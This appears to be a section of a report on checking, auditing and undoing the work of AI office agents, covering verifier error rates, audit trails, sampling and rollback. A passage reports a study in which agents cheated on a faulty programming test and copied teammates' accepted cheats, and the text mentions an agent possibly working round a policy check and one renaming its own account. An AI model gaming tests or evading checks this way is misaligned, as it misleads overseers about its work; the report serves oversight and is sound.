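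The false alarm result is more informative. The rules flagged none of 207 normal runs with correct answers, but those runs cover only 25 different questions, repeated across models and attempts. Ye and Lin calculate that the false alarm rate could still be as high as 4% if each combination of question and model is counted once, or about 11% if each question is counted once.

They also tested a fault that the rules can't detect. In 100 runs, the agent had all its tools, but the tools returned either nothing or text from the wrong datasheet. The agent usually declined to answer. It gave eight answers, all wrong, and six of them were faithful readings of the wrong datasheet. The tool log looked normal. A different check searched the correct datasheet for the text that the agent had quoted. It flagged all 11 runs with a stored quotation from the wrong datasheet, including the six that had produced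 an answer.

Both checks would be easy to add to office work. The first would have caught the agent that summarised the Team Morale document without opening it. The second could catch an invoice amount taken from the wrong PDF, as long as the agent has to quote the line it read and a program has a record of which PDF is the right one.

### Why most flags can be false

A verifier's flags become less reliable as errors become rarer. Suppose an agent enters 1,000 records and 2% are wrong. A verifier has an 80% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate:

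| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong records | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Correct records | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 flags, about one in four, point to a real error. In general, if *p* is the share of records that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The verifier is still worth having. A clerk has 65 records to examine instead of 1,000, and the error rate among the unflagged records is about 0.4%, compared with 2% across all 1,000. But people who see three false flags for every real one learn to click "approve". If the clerk recognises 60% of the real errors among the flags, roughly the rate in inspection experiments, the office corrects about 10 of its 20 errors.

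The formula also shows why a verifier that does well on a benchmark can be much less reliable at work if errors are rarer there. In OSReward, 57% of the runs were failures, and about 93% of the runs Claude Opus 4.8 rejected had in fact failed. If 2% of records were wrong and its detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, only 17% of the records it flagged would contain errors. Microsoft's verifier, with its 31% false alarm rate, would flag about 320 of the 1,000 records to catch 18 errors.

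For routine work with few errors, a low false alarm rate can therefore matter more than a high detection rate. A rule that catches only 30% of the errors but wrongly flags only one correct record in a thousand would produce about seven flags, six of them real errors. An office can run several such rules first and use an AI verifier only for work that the rules can't check.

### When a second check adds little

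A second verifier with the same 80% detection rate might seem to reduce the four missed errors to less than one. It would if the two verifiers' mistakes were independent, because each would miss 20% of errors and both would miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). As with human reviewers, the gain is smaller if they tend to miss the same errors. When each misses a share *m* and the correlation between their misses is *r*, both miss

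*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

The same formula works for false alarms. The next table assumes that a record goes to a clerk if either verifier flags it.

| Correlation between the verifiers' mistakes | Errors missed, out of 20 | False flags, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.8 | 96 |
| 0.7 | 3.0 | 63 |
| 1 (identical) | 4.0 | 49 |

At a correlation of 0.7, the second verifier finds one more error and adds 14 false flags.

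Running the same AI model again is the easiest second check to arrange, but often the least useful. When Sun, Cheng and colleagues repeated judgements with the same model and input, 6% to 9% of the verdicts changed. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, so the changes must have introduced about as many errors as they fixed.

Combining votes from different models helps somewhat more. Three verifiers that are each right about 90% of the time would reach about 97% by majority vote if their mistakes were independent. In the OSReward test, a vote among the top three improved on the best single model by only about one point, because they failed on many of the same runs. On 99% of the runs, at least one model in the wider pool was right, but voting doesn't reliably identify which one.

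Other fields show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, against a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 that it cites for human forecasters. Forecasting probably overstates the overlap to expect in office work, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong at once, while a misread invoice involves no such surprise. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used questions with known answers and counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer. Models from the same developer or with the same basic architecture overlapped more, and so did more accurate models. A more accurate verifier may therefore share more of the agent's mistakes.

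None of these studies measured shared errors in bookkeeping, so I wouldn't estimate the correlation there. But the safest way to lower it is for the check to use different evidence as well as a different model. For example, a plain script that compares the ledger with the supplier's statement doesn't depend on the agent's screenshot.

Agents can also lose what independence they had by reading each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade cheating by writing code just to pass that test. In one experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

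Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent more of them. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats in the team's record went on to cheat. Behavior differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Bookkeeping errors might also spread this way, because offices give agents earlier entries as examples. Nobody has shown that they do, and an honest misreading differs from deliberate cheating on programming tests. But if last month's ledger contains an unexplained £600 adjustment that passed every check, an agent may take it for the normal way to close a gap. Labelling the old entry as wrong may not be enough. In Vaid's experiments, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%, so it would be safer to leave the bad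 entry out of the examples.

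## What can a later audit find, and how much must it sample?

A later audit needs records good enough to check an old action, and a way of choosing which actions to check. Six months after the agent posts the electricity bill, an auditor picks the £3,740 entry out of the ledger. If the office kept the PDF, the auditor can find the error in a minute. If somebody has deleted the email, the auditor has only the ledger entry and a bank payment to compare, and they match.

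### What the audit trail must hold

An audit trail is a lasting record of who or what changed which item, when, from what value and to what value. An agent's trail needs a few more things:

| What to keep | In the electricity case | What an auditor can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | "Enter this week's supplier invoices", and who gave it | Whether the agent did something nobody asked for |
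| The source as the agent saw it | The PDF, and the screenshot from which the agent read the amount | Whether the agent misread the bill or the bill itself was wrong |
| Values before and after | No entry before, £3,740 after | What to restore or correct |
| The agent's identity and version | The agent's own account name, the person it acted for, the AI model and its settings | Which other entries may have the same fault |
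| Any approval | Who approved the payment, when, and the amount and recipient on the prompt | Whether the person approved this payment or a different one |

One gap in a log can make a later check impossible. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that shows an agent querying a database but leaves out the query and the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct the action. In another of its examples, an agent sends an email with a person's approval, but the record omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier version. An auditor can't tell whether the agent fixed the problem or found a way round the check. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) similarly recommends preserving the whole ordered sequence of actions, because the harm often lies in the sequence and not in any one step.

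The model version is easy to forget because the office doesn't choose it, and a vendor can replace the model overnight without renaming the product. For uses with significant impact, COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) recommends logging the prompts, outputs, system messages, model version, parameters and plugins. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says the record should also show whether an agent worked independently or on behalf of a particular person.

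Keeping a full record creates a privacy problem, because screenshots of a mailbox can contain salaries or medical notes. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends keeping the record minimal enough to protect privacy and restricting access by role. It also advises against writing only "verified" in a record. An entry should identify who or what did the check, what evidence they used and how independent they were of the agent.

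### Why the agent's own account isn't enough

The agent's log for the electricity bill would probably read "Amount due: £3,740. Posted: £3,740." The two figures agree because one misreading produced both.

An agent's written reasoning can help an auditor decide where to look, but it can't prove that the agent opened the right document. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends recording this reasoning, including the plans the agent rejected. IMDA warns, however, that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did.

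In one of IMDA's examples, the automation company Dayos lets an agent resolve about 60% of its internal IT tickets, such as password resets and access requests, without an engineer. Each action produces a chain of reasoning and a confidence score, and a reviewer audits a selection of them every two weeks. If the agent gave an employee access to the wrong folder, its reasoning could still look sensible. To catch the error, the reviewer would need to compare the folder's list of permissions with the employee's request.

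Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works through an invented case in which three systems keep separate records. A firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The audit covers emails with attachments in March, and the firm's policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment beforehand. The agent logs its own actions, an authorisation server logs each permission that a person grants, and a mail gateway logs each delivery. Three of the emails turn out differently:

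- For one, all the records agree. The server shows that a person approved the recipient and the file, and the gateway shows the delivery four seconds later.
- For another, the agent's log shows that the user confirmed the email in a chat window. The gateway shows a delivery to an outside press address, but the server holds no permission for it. If the server's log is complete, the firm's statement is false.
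- For a third, the agent's log names no permission, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour. Nobody can tell whether the email met the policy.

An auditor who read only the agent's log might have accepted the second email, because it had a confirmation attached. Even with the full set of records, an auditor can't tell what the user understood when clicking.

Some vendors offer protection against tampering with the log. One method is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it, so that a later change to any entry becomes visible. Nian and colleagues found that checking actions before they ran and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is little reason to go without them. But a hash chain protects only what the agent wrote down, so to find an action missing from the log, an auditor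 needs a record that the agent doesn't write, such as the bank's list of payments.

Screenshots and application logs have different gaps. A screenshot can show the bill as the agent saw it, but not the rows below the edge of the window, the formula behind a displayed number, or whether the program saved the change. The accounting system's log records that a user account posted £3,740 at 10.02, but not the PDF, the instruction, or anything the agent did in the mail program. An office needs both, with a shared transaction number to connect them.

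### How many records to check

Suppose a share *p* of an agent's records are wrong and an auditor picks *n* of them at random. As with errors over many steps, the chance that all *n* are correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have a probability *c* of seeing at least one error, the auditor needs

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 1 − *c*

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*)

rounded up to a whole record. The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every error in the sample. If the auditor recognises only a share *d* of them, *pd* replaces *p*. With *c* at 95%:

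| Share of records that are wrong | Records needed, perfect auditor | Records needed, auditor who recognises 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

The 60% is roughly the average from the spreadsheet inspection experiments. Comparing one amount with one PDF should be easier than finding a faulty formula, so the true figure for invoices may lie between the two columns.

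The top row is close to an example in *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies. In the example, auditors can tolerate a 5% rate of departures from a control, and they sample 60 items. They may conclude that the risk of a higher true rate is acceptably low if they find no departures, and too high if they find two or more. If the true rate were exactly 5%, a sample of 60 would contain no departures 4.6% of the time.

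A set of records can contain many errors even if a sample from it has none. If an office checks 299 records and finds no errors, it has good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, but at a rate of 0.5%, 10,000 records would still contain 50 errors. Equally good evidence that the rate is below 0.1% requires checking 2,995 records without finding an error, which takes about 100 hours at two minutes a record.

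When a sample contains errors, the auditor uses them to estimate the total error. In a PCAOB example, an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000. The sample is a twentieth of the items, so the projected overstatement is $60,000. The auditor also has to consider what caused the errors. If a sampled invoice is wrong because the agent misread a foreign supplier's decimal comma, someone should check every invoice from that supplier.

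Missing evidence should also count as a departure from the control being tested. Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors ordinarily treat a selected item that way if they can't examine it. An office that samples 300 agent entries and can't find the source for eight of them should do the same. Replacing those eight with entries whose sources are available would hide the weakness the audit is meant to find.

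### Finding one costly error among 10,000 records

A random sample is a good way to estimate how often an agent makes mistakes, but a poor way to find a particular one. If one payment among 10,000 has gone to the wrong company, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to check 9,500 payments.

According to PCAOB guidance, the number of items has virtually no effect on sample size unless the population is very small. This applies to error rates. If 1% of records are wrong, a sample of about 300 will probably include an error whether the office has 10,000 records or a million, because the larger set contains proportionally more errors. It doesn't apply to a single error, which becomes harder to find as the number of records grows.

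The simplest remedy is to check every item that could do serious damage by itself. Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors examine all items for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, such as those that could each contain an error larger than the auditor can accept for the account. They sample only from the rest. An office might check all 120 of its payments above £10,000 and sample the other 9,880.

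For the remaining payments, auditors can make the chance of selection proportional to the amount. They treat the payments as one long line of pounds and select pounds at regular intervals from a random starting point. Whichever payment contains a selected pound goes into the sample. If the payments total *T* and the auditor selects *n* pounds, a payment of *x* has a selection probability of

*nx* / *T*

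up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the office applies this to all 10,000 payments, which total £5 million, and selects 300 pounds. The interval is then £16,667, and any payment at least that large is certain to be in the sample. The £3,740 electricity payment has a 22% chance instead of 3%, while a £50 refund has a 0.3% chance.

The weighting uses the recorded amount, so it makes errors that understate an amount harder to catch. If the agent enters a £37,400 bill as £374, the entry's chance of selection is 2.2%, lower than in an ordinary random sample. A bill that the agent never entered can't be selected. PCAOB's standard directs auditors looking for omissions to sample from a source that would include the missing items, such as shipping documents when they suspect unrecorded sales. For an invoice agent, that means starting with the emails in the inbox and checking that each bill is in the ledger.

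Some important records have no monetary amount. A changed bank account number can misdirect every future payment to a supplier, and a wrong follow-up date can delay a patient's examination. If there are few such changes, an office can check them all. Otherwise, it can sample them separately so that thousands of routine entries don't take their place in the sample.

### Why an update calls for a new sample

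A sample is evidence only about the records the auditor drew it from. If the vendor changes the model on the 26th, 300 clean records from the first three weeks of the month can't show whether the agent made errors in the last few days.

For example, suppose an agent enters 500 records a day for 20 working days. It makes no errors for the first 18 days, but after an update it gets 5% of records wrong on the last two. The month's 10,000 records then contain 50 errors, all among the last 1,000. A random sample of 300 from the whole month has about a 78% chance of including at least one error. A random sample of only 59 from the records made after the update has a 95% chance. A reviewer can also check this smaller sample on the first afternoon after the update, before the agent makes most of the errors.

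Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors testing a control should ideally be able to select items from the entire period. This helps them find short faults, but if they spread a sample evenly over 20 days, only a tenth of it will come from a fault that lasted two days. It is better to divide the records by model version and sample each group, but auditors can do this only if the audit trail includes the version.

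COSO gives an illustrative case of a legal team that uses AI to extract contract clauses. A vendor updates its optical character recognition, the software that turns scanned pages into text, and the extraction gets worse. Quarterly monitoring flags the problem, and the team returns to the old version within 24 hours. However, a quarterly check can leave a fault in place for nearly three months before anyone notices it. In another COSO example, an accounting team takes a sample after every change to the confidence threshold above which an agent posts entries automatically. Sampling after every software update would also be better than waiting for a quarterly check.

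Events other than the vendor's update can also trigger a review. IMDA's list of reasons includes changes to an agent's tools, shifts in the business and unusual behaviour. A supplier's new invoice layout is also a reason for one, because the agent may misread every invoice that uses it. When the vendor doesn't announce its updates, a small daily sample gives some protection, though at ten records a day it would take about six working days to reach 59 records.

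### Planting known errors

If an audit finds no errors, the records may be correct or the auditors may have missed something. The PCAOB's standard calls the second possibility nonsampling risk and notes that it can remain even if auditors examine every item.

IMDA suggests monitoring how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. Like the 97% approval rate, these figures alone can't show whether reviewers are catching errors. One way to find out is to plant known errors, as Anthropic did when it showed testers a dangerous command. Similarly, the operator who planted a fault discovered that 67 automatic checks were passing without testing anything.

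An accounts department could do it as follows:

1. A manager copies a batch of finished entries and changes 20 of them, for instance by swapping two digits or choosing a similar supplier.
2. The manager keeps a list of the changes where the reviewers can't see it.
3. The reviewers check the batch in the usual way and at the usual speed.
4. The manager counts how many of the 20 they found, then deletes the copy so that no planted error can reach a payment.

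Suppose the reviewers find 12 of the 20 planted errors, a detection rate of 60%, and nine real errors. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, the batch contained about 9 / 0.6 = 15 real errors, of which about six remain undetected.

With only 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 36% to 81%, which would put the number of real errors anywhere between 11 and 25. A bigger problem is that planted errors may be easier to spot than the agent's own mistakes. Reusing errors the office has already found in the agent's work makes the test more realistic, but leaves out the kinds nobody has noticed. The manager should also plant some omissions.

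COSO also recommends running the AI itself on test cases with known answers, much like the test invoices for bots.

### Which rules apply in late 2026

As of early December 2026, the sampling rules with the clearest legal force are written for auditors. When registered accounting firms prepare an audit report, they must follow all applicable PCAOB standards that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has approved. These include the sampling standard, which dates from 1983 and covers tests of account balances and internal controls. An amendment to its paragraph on nonsampling risk takes effect on 15 December. The standard doesn't mention AI or require a company to sample its own agents' work, but a public company whose agents post to the ledger should expect its auditors to test those entries and the controls over them.

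COSO's paper on internal controls for generative AI isn't binding, and COSO presents it as general information, not professional advice. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* dates the paper's release to 23 February 2026 and describes it as building on COSO's 2013 internal control framework. COSO's earlier paper on robotic process automation (RPA) dealt with scripted bots.

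The most useful idea for auditors in COSO's guidance is the distinction between relying on AI and using its suggestions. If an agent matches journal entries to documents and a manager approves them by looking only at the agent's output, the company is relying on the AI. COSO then expects the company to document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain its sampling, and keep enough evidence to show that the control worked. If an employee independently repeats the match, on all the items or on a sample, the company may need less evidence about the AI. Many offices probably rely on agents without having decided to, because a manager who approves entries after reading a summary hasn't repeated the match.

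IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A Singapore company can therefore ignore the framework's advice on logs without breaking a rule, but it may then find it harder to explain a wrong payment.

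The EU AI Act is binding law, but its logging and oversight duties apply only to high-risk AI systems, so they leave out some office work. Article 12 requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations and stay aware of automation bias. Neither duty applies yet. The National Law Review reported that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

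The stand-alone category includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers could therefore fall under the two articles. One that posts supplier invoices, updates a sales forecast or books meetings ordinarily would not, even if its mistakes are expensive. The classification depends on the use, so the same product could be high-risk in personnel but not in accounts payable. A separate, wider duty already applies. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that companies providing or using AI systems must take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who work with them.

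Zhao points out that even where Article 12 applies, it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular question. Technical standards may eventually fill this gap, but those Zhao reviewed in September were still drafts. One, from the Internet Engineering Task Force, sets seven minimum fields for an agent's audit record. They include the action the agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A log that met only this minimum could show that an agent had made a payment, but not the amount or the recipient.

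## What can be undone once an error has spread?

By the time an auditor samples the electricity bill and finds the wrong £3,740, the bank has paid the money and the forecast may have gone to the board. A rollback, which returns files or records to an earlier state, removes some of these effects. For others, the office needs a compensating action, such as a correcting journal entry, which offsets an action that nobody can erase.

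*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context, meaning everything it has read and written during the task, from the outside world. Software can always cut the context back to an earlier point. In the outside world, it depends on the action. If *W* is the state of the world, an action *a* is strictly reversible when a second action *a*⁻¹ can put everything back:

*a*⁻¹(*a*(*W*)) = *W*

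Few office actions meet this definition once another person has seen the result.

| Action | What restores the state | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a versioned file | Opening the earlier version | Copies that people downloaded or forwarded |
| Changing a shared record | Writing back the old value, if the audit trail has it | Anything people did after reading the wrong value |
| Posting to a ledger | A correcting entry | Both entries in the history, and reports already run |
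| Sending mail | Cancelling it before it leaves; afterwards, only a correction | The recipient's knowledge of the first message |
| Paying | A reversal or a refund | Delay, and the risk that the money never comes back |
| Disclosing personal data | Nothing; closing access stops further copying | Every copy already made |
| Submitting a binding bid | Only what the rules or the other party allow | The obligation, as TransAlta discovered |

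The repair can also depend on when the error is found. If the office finds the misread bill before Friday's payment, a correcting entry takes £600 off both the expense and the debt to the supplier. After the payment, the debt is gone, so the same entry shows the supplier owing the office £600, and somebody has to collect it.

### Keeping an action reversible

A *snapshot* is a copy of files or records at one moment. The software saves one before the agent starts and restores it if the work turns out to be wrong. It can store only the blocks of data that change instead of copying everything each time. The personal assistant whose backup failed unnoticed for 60 days had nothing recent to restore from that disk, so an office should occasionally test a backup by restoring it to a spare folder and opening the files.

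A *staging area* keeps the agent's work separate from live records. The agent enters invoices as drafts, a clerk or a program compares them with the PDFs, and only the drafts that pass go into the ledger. Deleting a bad draft leaves nothing to repair, as long as no report or other program uses the drafts.

*Delayed release* holds a finished action for a set time so that anyone who spots an error can cancel it. A mail server might hold the agent's messages for 30 minutes, and the accounting system might hold the payment file until four o'clock. The delay only helps if someone checks the work during it, so holding a message from 2.00 to 2.30 in the morning is no use if nobody is working then.

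A *transaction* groups changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. For the electricity bill, it would work like this:

1. The database opens a transaction.
2. The agent's software writes the expense and the debt to the supplier.
3. If both writes succeed, the database commits them, and other users can see them.
4. If either fails, the database discards both.

A database transaction prevents a half-posted bill, but both halves of an incorrect £3,740 entry would still succeed and commit together. To stop a silent error like this, a verifier has to compare the entry with the PDF between the second and third steps. The office's database also cannot include the bank or a customer's mailbox in its transaction.

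Undoing work that crosses several systems requires a compensating action for each step. If the agent takes the steps *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ, the software undoes them, latest first, with the compensating actions *c*ₙ, …, *c*₂, *c*₁. *POLAR* (2026) traces this method to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem, who called such a sequence of steps a saga.

The order of compensating actions matters even for a single cell. Suppose an agent changes an amount from £3,140 to £3,740, and later from £3,740 to £3,900. Undoing the first change means setting the amount to £3,140, and undoing the second means setting it to £3,740. Undoing the latest change first restores the correct amount, £3,140, while following the original order leaves it at £3,740. The same applies if an agent creates a supplier, posts a bill and schedules a payment. Deleting the supplier first leaves a bill and a scheduled payment with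 no supplier.

### Systems that undo an agent's actions

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed letting an agent act first and having a person judge the outcome, because results are often easier to check than proposed code or actions. This is only safe if the person can reverse a bad result. Their design therefore included an undo function, and grouped actions so that the software didn't have to save every intermediate state. For example, the software could keep a local copy of an email before deleting it, so that the deletion could be undone.

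For actions that cannot be undone, such as an email sent some time ago, Patil and colleagues proposed "damage confinement", or limiting in advance what the agent can do. A user might let it read email but not send any. *Parallax* (2026) saves the state before any destructive action, but recommends human approval for irreversible actions that affect external systems.

Rollback was still rare two years later. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of it in 27 of 435 works. That count includes correcting a stored fact, reversing a half-finished workflow, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment or a deletion. Undoing outside effects was the rarest of the three.

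The newer systems differ in how they decide what to reverse. As *POLAR* describes them, SagaLLM (2025) has an AI model write the compensating actions when it builds the workflow, and runs them in reverse order if the workflow fails. STRATUS (2026) keeps a stack of the actions taken, and a separate "undo agent" reverses them if a measure of severity gets worse. *POLAR* objects that nobody can inspect the recovery path in either system before the agent acts. Office staff would want to know beforehand whether "undo" on a payment means cancelling it or asking for a refund.

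Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, built a system that restores an agent's own machine and an outside database together:

1. Between two of the agent's actions, the software freezes the closed-off part of the machine where the agent works. It saves the files and running programs, and notes how far the agent has got in its sequence of database requests.
2. When the agent asks to change the database, an intermediary program saves the old rows, makes the change and records which rows it affected, all in one transaction.
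3. On rollback, the intermediary reverses every database change since the snapshot, the latest first.
4. The software restores the files and programs.
5. The agent keeps its memory of the failed attempt and receives a note describing the restored state.

The fifth step prevents an agent from relying on a history of changes that no longer exist. *AgentRewind* (2026) also restores context and environment together and keeps a separate memory of earlier attempts.

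With Planarian, taking a snapshot after every request and then rolling back added only 3% to the completion time on 50 database tasks and 1% on nine system administration tasks. Guo and colleagues obtained these figures by replaying recorded actions, so they didn't measure how often anyone would notice a mistake or choose the right snapshot.

In a separate test on computer games, an agent that could return to an earlier point after losing scored 15 times as much in a Mario game as one that couldn't, and 1.4 times as much in two others. Some of the gain had another cause, since an agent whose game took snapshots but never went back also scored higher than one without snapshots. Losing a game is also an obvious signal to go back, and an agent that has misread a bill gets no such signal.

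Planarian's prototype can reverse only database changes. As a precaution, it rejects any request to an outside service that it can't undo, which would rule out most mail and payments. Planarian also assumes that nobody else is changing the same data, which is seldom true of a shared ledger.

### Why restoring one file can make things worse

Suppose the office discovers the misread bill on Monday and restores the ledger to its state on the previous Thursday morning, before the agent posted the bill. This removes the £3,740 from the ledger, but the bank has still paid it, and the forecast for the year is still £44,880. The restored ledger also no longer matches the bank's records, as it did before the restore.

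In a similar example from Guo and colleagues, an agent corrects records in an outside database and writes a local report of its changes. If someone then restores the old version of the report but not the database, the report no longer matches the records.

The restored ledger also has no record of the bill, so an agent that finds the email again could enter the bill and pay it a second time. Wang and colleagues note that current rollback software often keeps no record of actions that have already taken effect outside the system, so a restored agent can repeat payments it has already made.

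Ordinary programs attach an identifier to each request so that the receiving system can ignore repeats. This works less well with an agent, because the model may word a repeated request differently. If the identifier comes from the text, "Invoice 0417" and "INV-417" look like separate bills. It is safer to have a script build the identifier from the supplier's account and the digits of the invoice number, and to keep a list of completed payments that a restore doesn't overwrite.

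Running the agent again may also reproduce the error. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them, but in 56 the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. For example, if the agent misread the bill because the digits were small, it needs a larger image before it tries again.

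The case of the agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" shows the limits of restoring an agent's earlier context. The agent would forget the change, but the false name would stay in the company's user directory. An administrator can easily repair this by looking up the old name and re-entering it, then explaining the stray message to the colleague who received it.

Restoring a snapshot can also erase good work. If an agent enters 50 records an hour and the office restores a ten o'clock snapshot at four, the office loses 300 records to correct perhaps one, along with any changes a clerk made in those six hours. Opening the snapshot as a separate copy avoids this, because someone can compare it with the current records and carry back only the values that need correcting.

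Undoing a change to a single field can also overwrite a later correction. Suppose an agent replaces a supplier's old address with a wrong one at ten, and a clerk enters the correct one at eleven. An automatic undo at noon would restore the old address. The system should undo the change only if the field still contains what the agent wrote, and otherwise pass the record to a person.

### Finding everything that used the wrong value

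A record of dependencies lists, for each document or entry, which others it took its values from and when. With such a record, the office can start at the misread bill and follow the links forward:

| Item | What it took from the item before | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger entry | £3,740, misread from the PDF | A correcting entry of £600 |
| Bank payment | £3,740 from the ledger | A refund or credit of £600 |
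| Forecast | 12 × £3,740 = £44,880 | Recalculation, giving £37,680 |
| Board memo | £44,880 within total costs | A corrected memo to everyone who received the first |

Each item may have been used in several places, so the search branches. It can stop wherever the corrected value makes no difference. If the memo rounds total costs to the nearest £100,000, for example, the £7,200 may not change anything in it.

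When the office cancels work through compensating actions, it starts with the last step. Corrections go in the opposite order, starting with the source, because recalculating the forecast before fixing the ledger would only produce £44,880 again.

Nobody can reliably reconstruct these links afterwards. *Always-On Agents* argues that software has to record what an action affects when the action happens, or a later rollback can't use that information. Spreadsheet links and database queries leave traces that a program can collect, but a manager who reads the forecast and types "about £45,000" into a slide leaves no such trace. Searching the office's files for 44,880 will find exact copies, but not the slide or a total that includes the figure. To find those, the office has to ask the people who opened the forecast.

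After a disclosure of personal data, the same list of readers shows whom to ask to delete their copies, though it can't undo the disclosure. It may also show that nobody has opened the file yet.

### How the clean-up grows

When someone finds a systematic fault, every record the agent has entered since the fault began is suspect. If the agent enters *r* records an hour and *t* hours pass before anyone notices, the number to check is

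*N* = *r* × *t*

At 50 records an hour and two minutes to check each one:

| Time before anyone notices | Records to check | Checking time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | about 8 | about a quarter of an hour |
| One 8-hour day | 400 | 13 hours |
| One 40-hour week | 2,000 | 67 hours |
| One 160-hour working month | 8,000 | 267 hours |

The work in the last row would take one person more than a month and a half, not counting the time needed to check the documents that used the records. If the agent also runs at night and on weekends, a 30-day month contains 720 hours and 36,000 records.

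A regular check doesn't always find a fault the first time. Suppose the office checks every *T* hours, each check has an independent chance *d* of noticing the fault, and the fault is equally likely to start at any moment. The first check comes *T*/2 hours later on average, and each check that misses the fault adds another *T*. The average time to detection is then

*T* × (1/*d* − 1/2)

A monthly check with a 60% chance of noticing an error takes an average of about 187 working hours, or 9,300 records, to catch it. A daily check with the same chance cuts this to about nine hours and 470 records. The real averages may be longer, because repeated checks tend to miss the same faults.

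If a fault makes every record wrong from some point on, the office can find where it began without checking every record. It checks a record from the middle of the month, then looks earlier if that record is wrong or later if it is right, halving the range each time. This takes at most 13 checks for 8,000 records. The method fails if the fault makes only some of the records wrong, because a correct record then doesn't show that the ones before it are correct.

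### Getting a mistaken payment back

The easiest remedy is to stop a payment before the bank makes it. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* lets customers of the US bank cancel or change a scheduled bill payment if the bank has a reasonable opportunity to act on the request first. The bank also sends only one payment if a customer schedules several to the same payee for the same amount on the same date. This would stop a restored agent from duplicating a payment on the same date, but not from repeating it the next day.

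Once a payment has been made, the options for undoing it depend on the country and the payment system. Many American companies pay suppliers through the ACH network, which carries transfers between banks. Nacha writes the network's rules, which allow a reversal only for specific errors, according to its summary *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024). Stockman Bank lists these errors for its business customers: a wrong amount, a wrong account number, a duplicate, or certain wrong dates.

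If an American office had paid a supplier $3,740 instead of $3,140, it would proceed as follows:

1. It sends the reversal within 24 hours of discovering the error, as Stockman Bank requires.
2. It reverses the full $3,740, not just the extra $600, and sends a correcting payment of $3,140.
3. The reversal reaches the supplier's bank within five banking days of the original settlement date.
4. The office notifies the supplier, whose consent it doesn't need.
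5. The supplier's bank processes the reversal or declines. It has no obligation to process it, and may return it if the account has too little money.

The five-day limit makes monthly reconciliation a poor safeguard for payments. If a month has 21 banking days and an office reconciles on the last one, only about a quarter of the month's payments are still recent enough to reverse. For the rest, the office has to ask the recipient for a refund or credit, which a regular supplier will probably agree to but a stranger may not.

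If an agent orders the wrong software licence but pays the correct price to the correct account, none of Stockman Bank's reasons for reversing a payment applies, so the office has to rely on the seller's returns policy.

A federal rule called Regulation E gives American consumers some protection against unauthorised electronic transfers, and can limit a customer's loss to $50 if they report the problem promptly. According to Wells Fargo's agreement, the rule doesn't cover business accounts, and the relevant section also excludes wire transfers. Even for a consumer, an unauthorised transfer is one that another person initiates "without actual authority". A customer who has given an agent permission to pay bills may find it hard to argue that a payment was unauthorised because the agent misread the amount.

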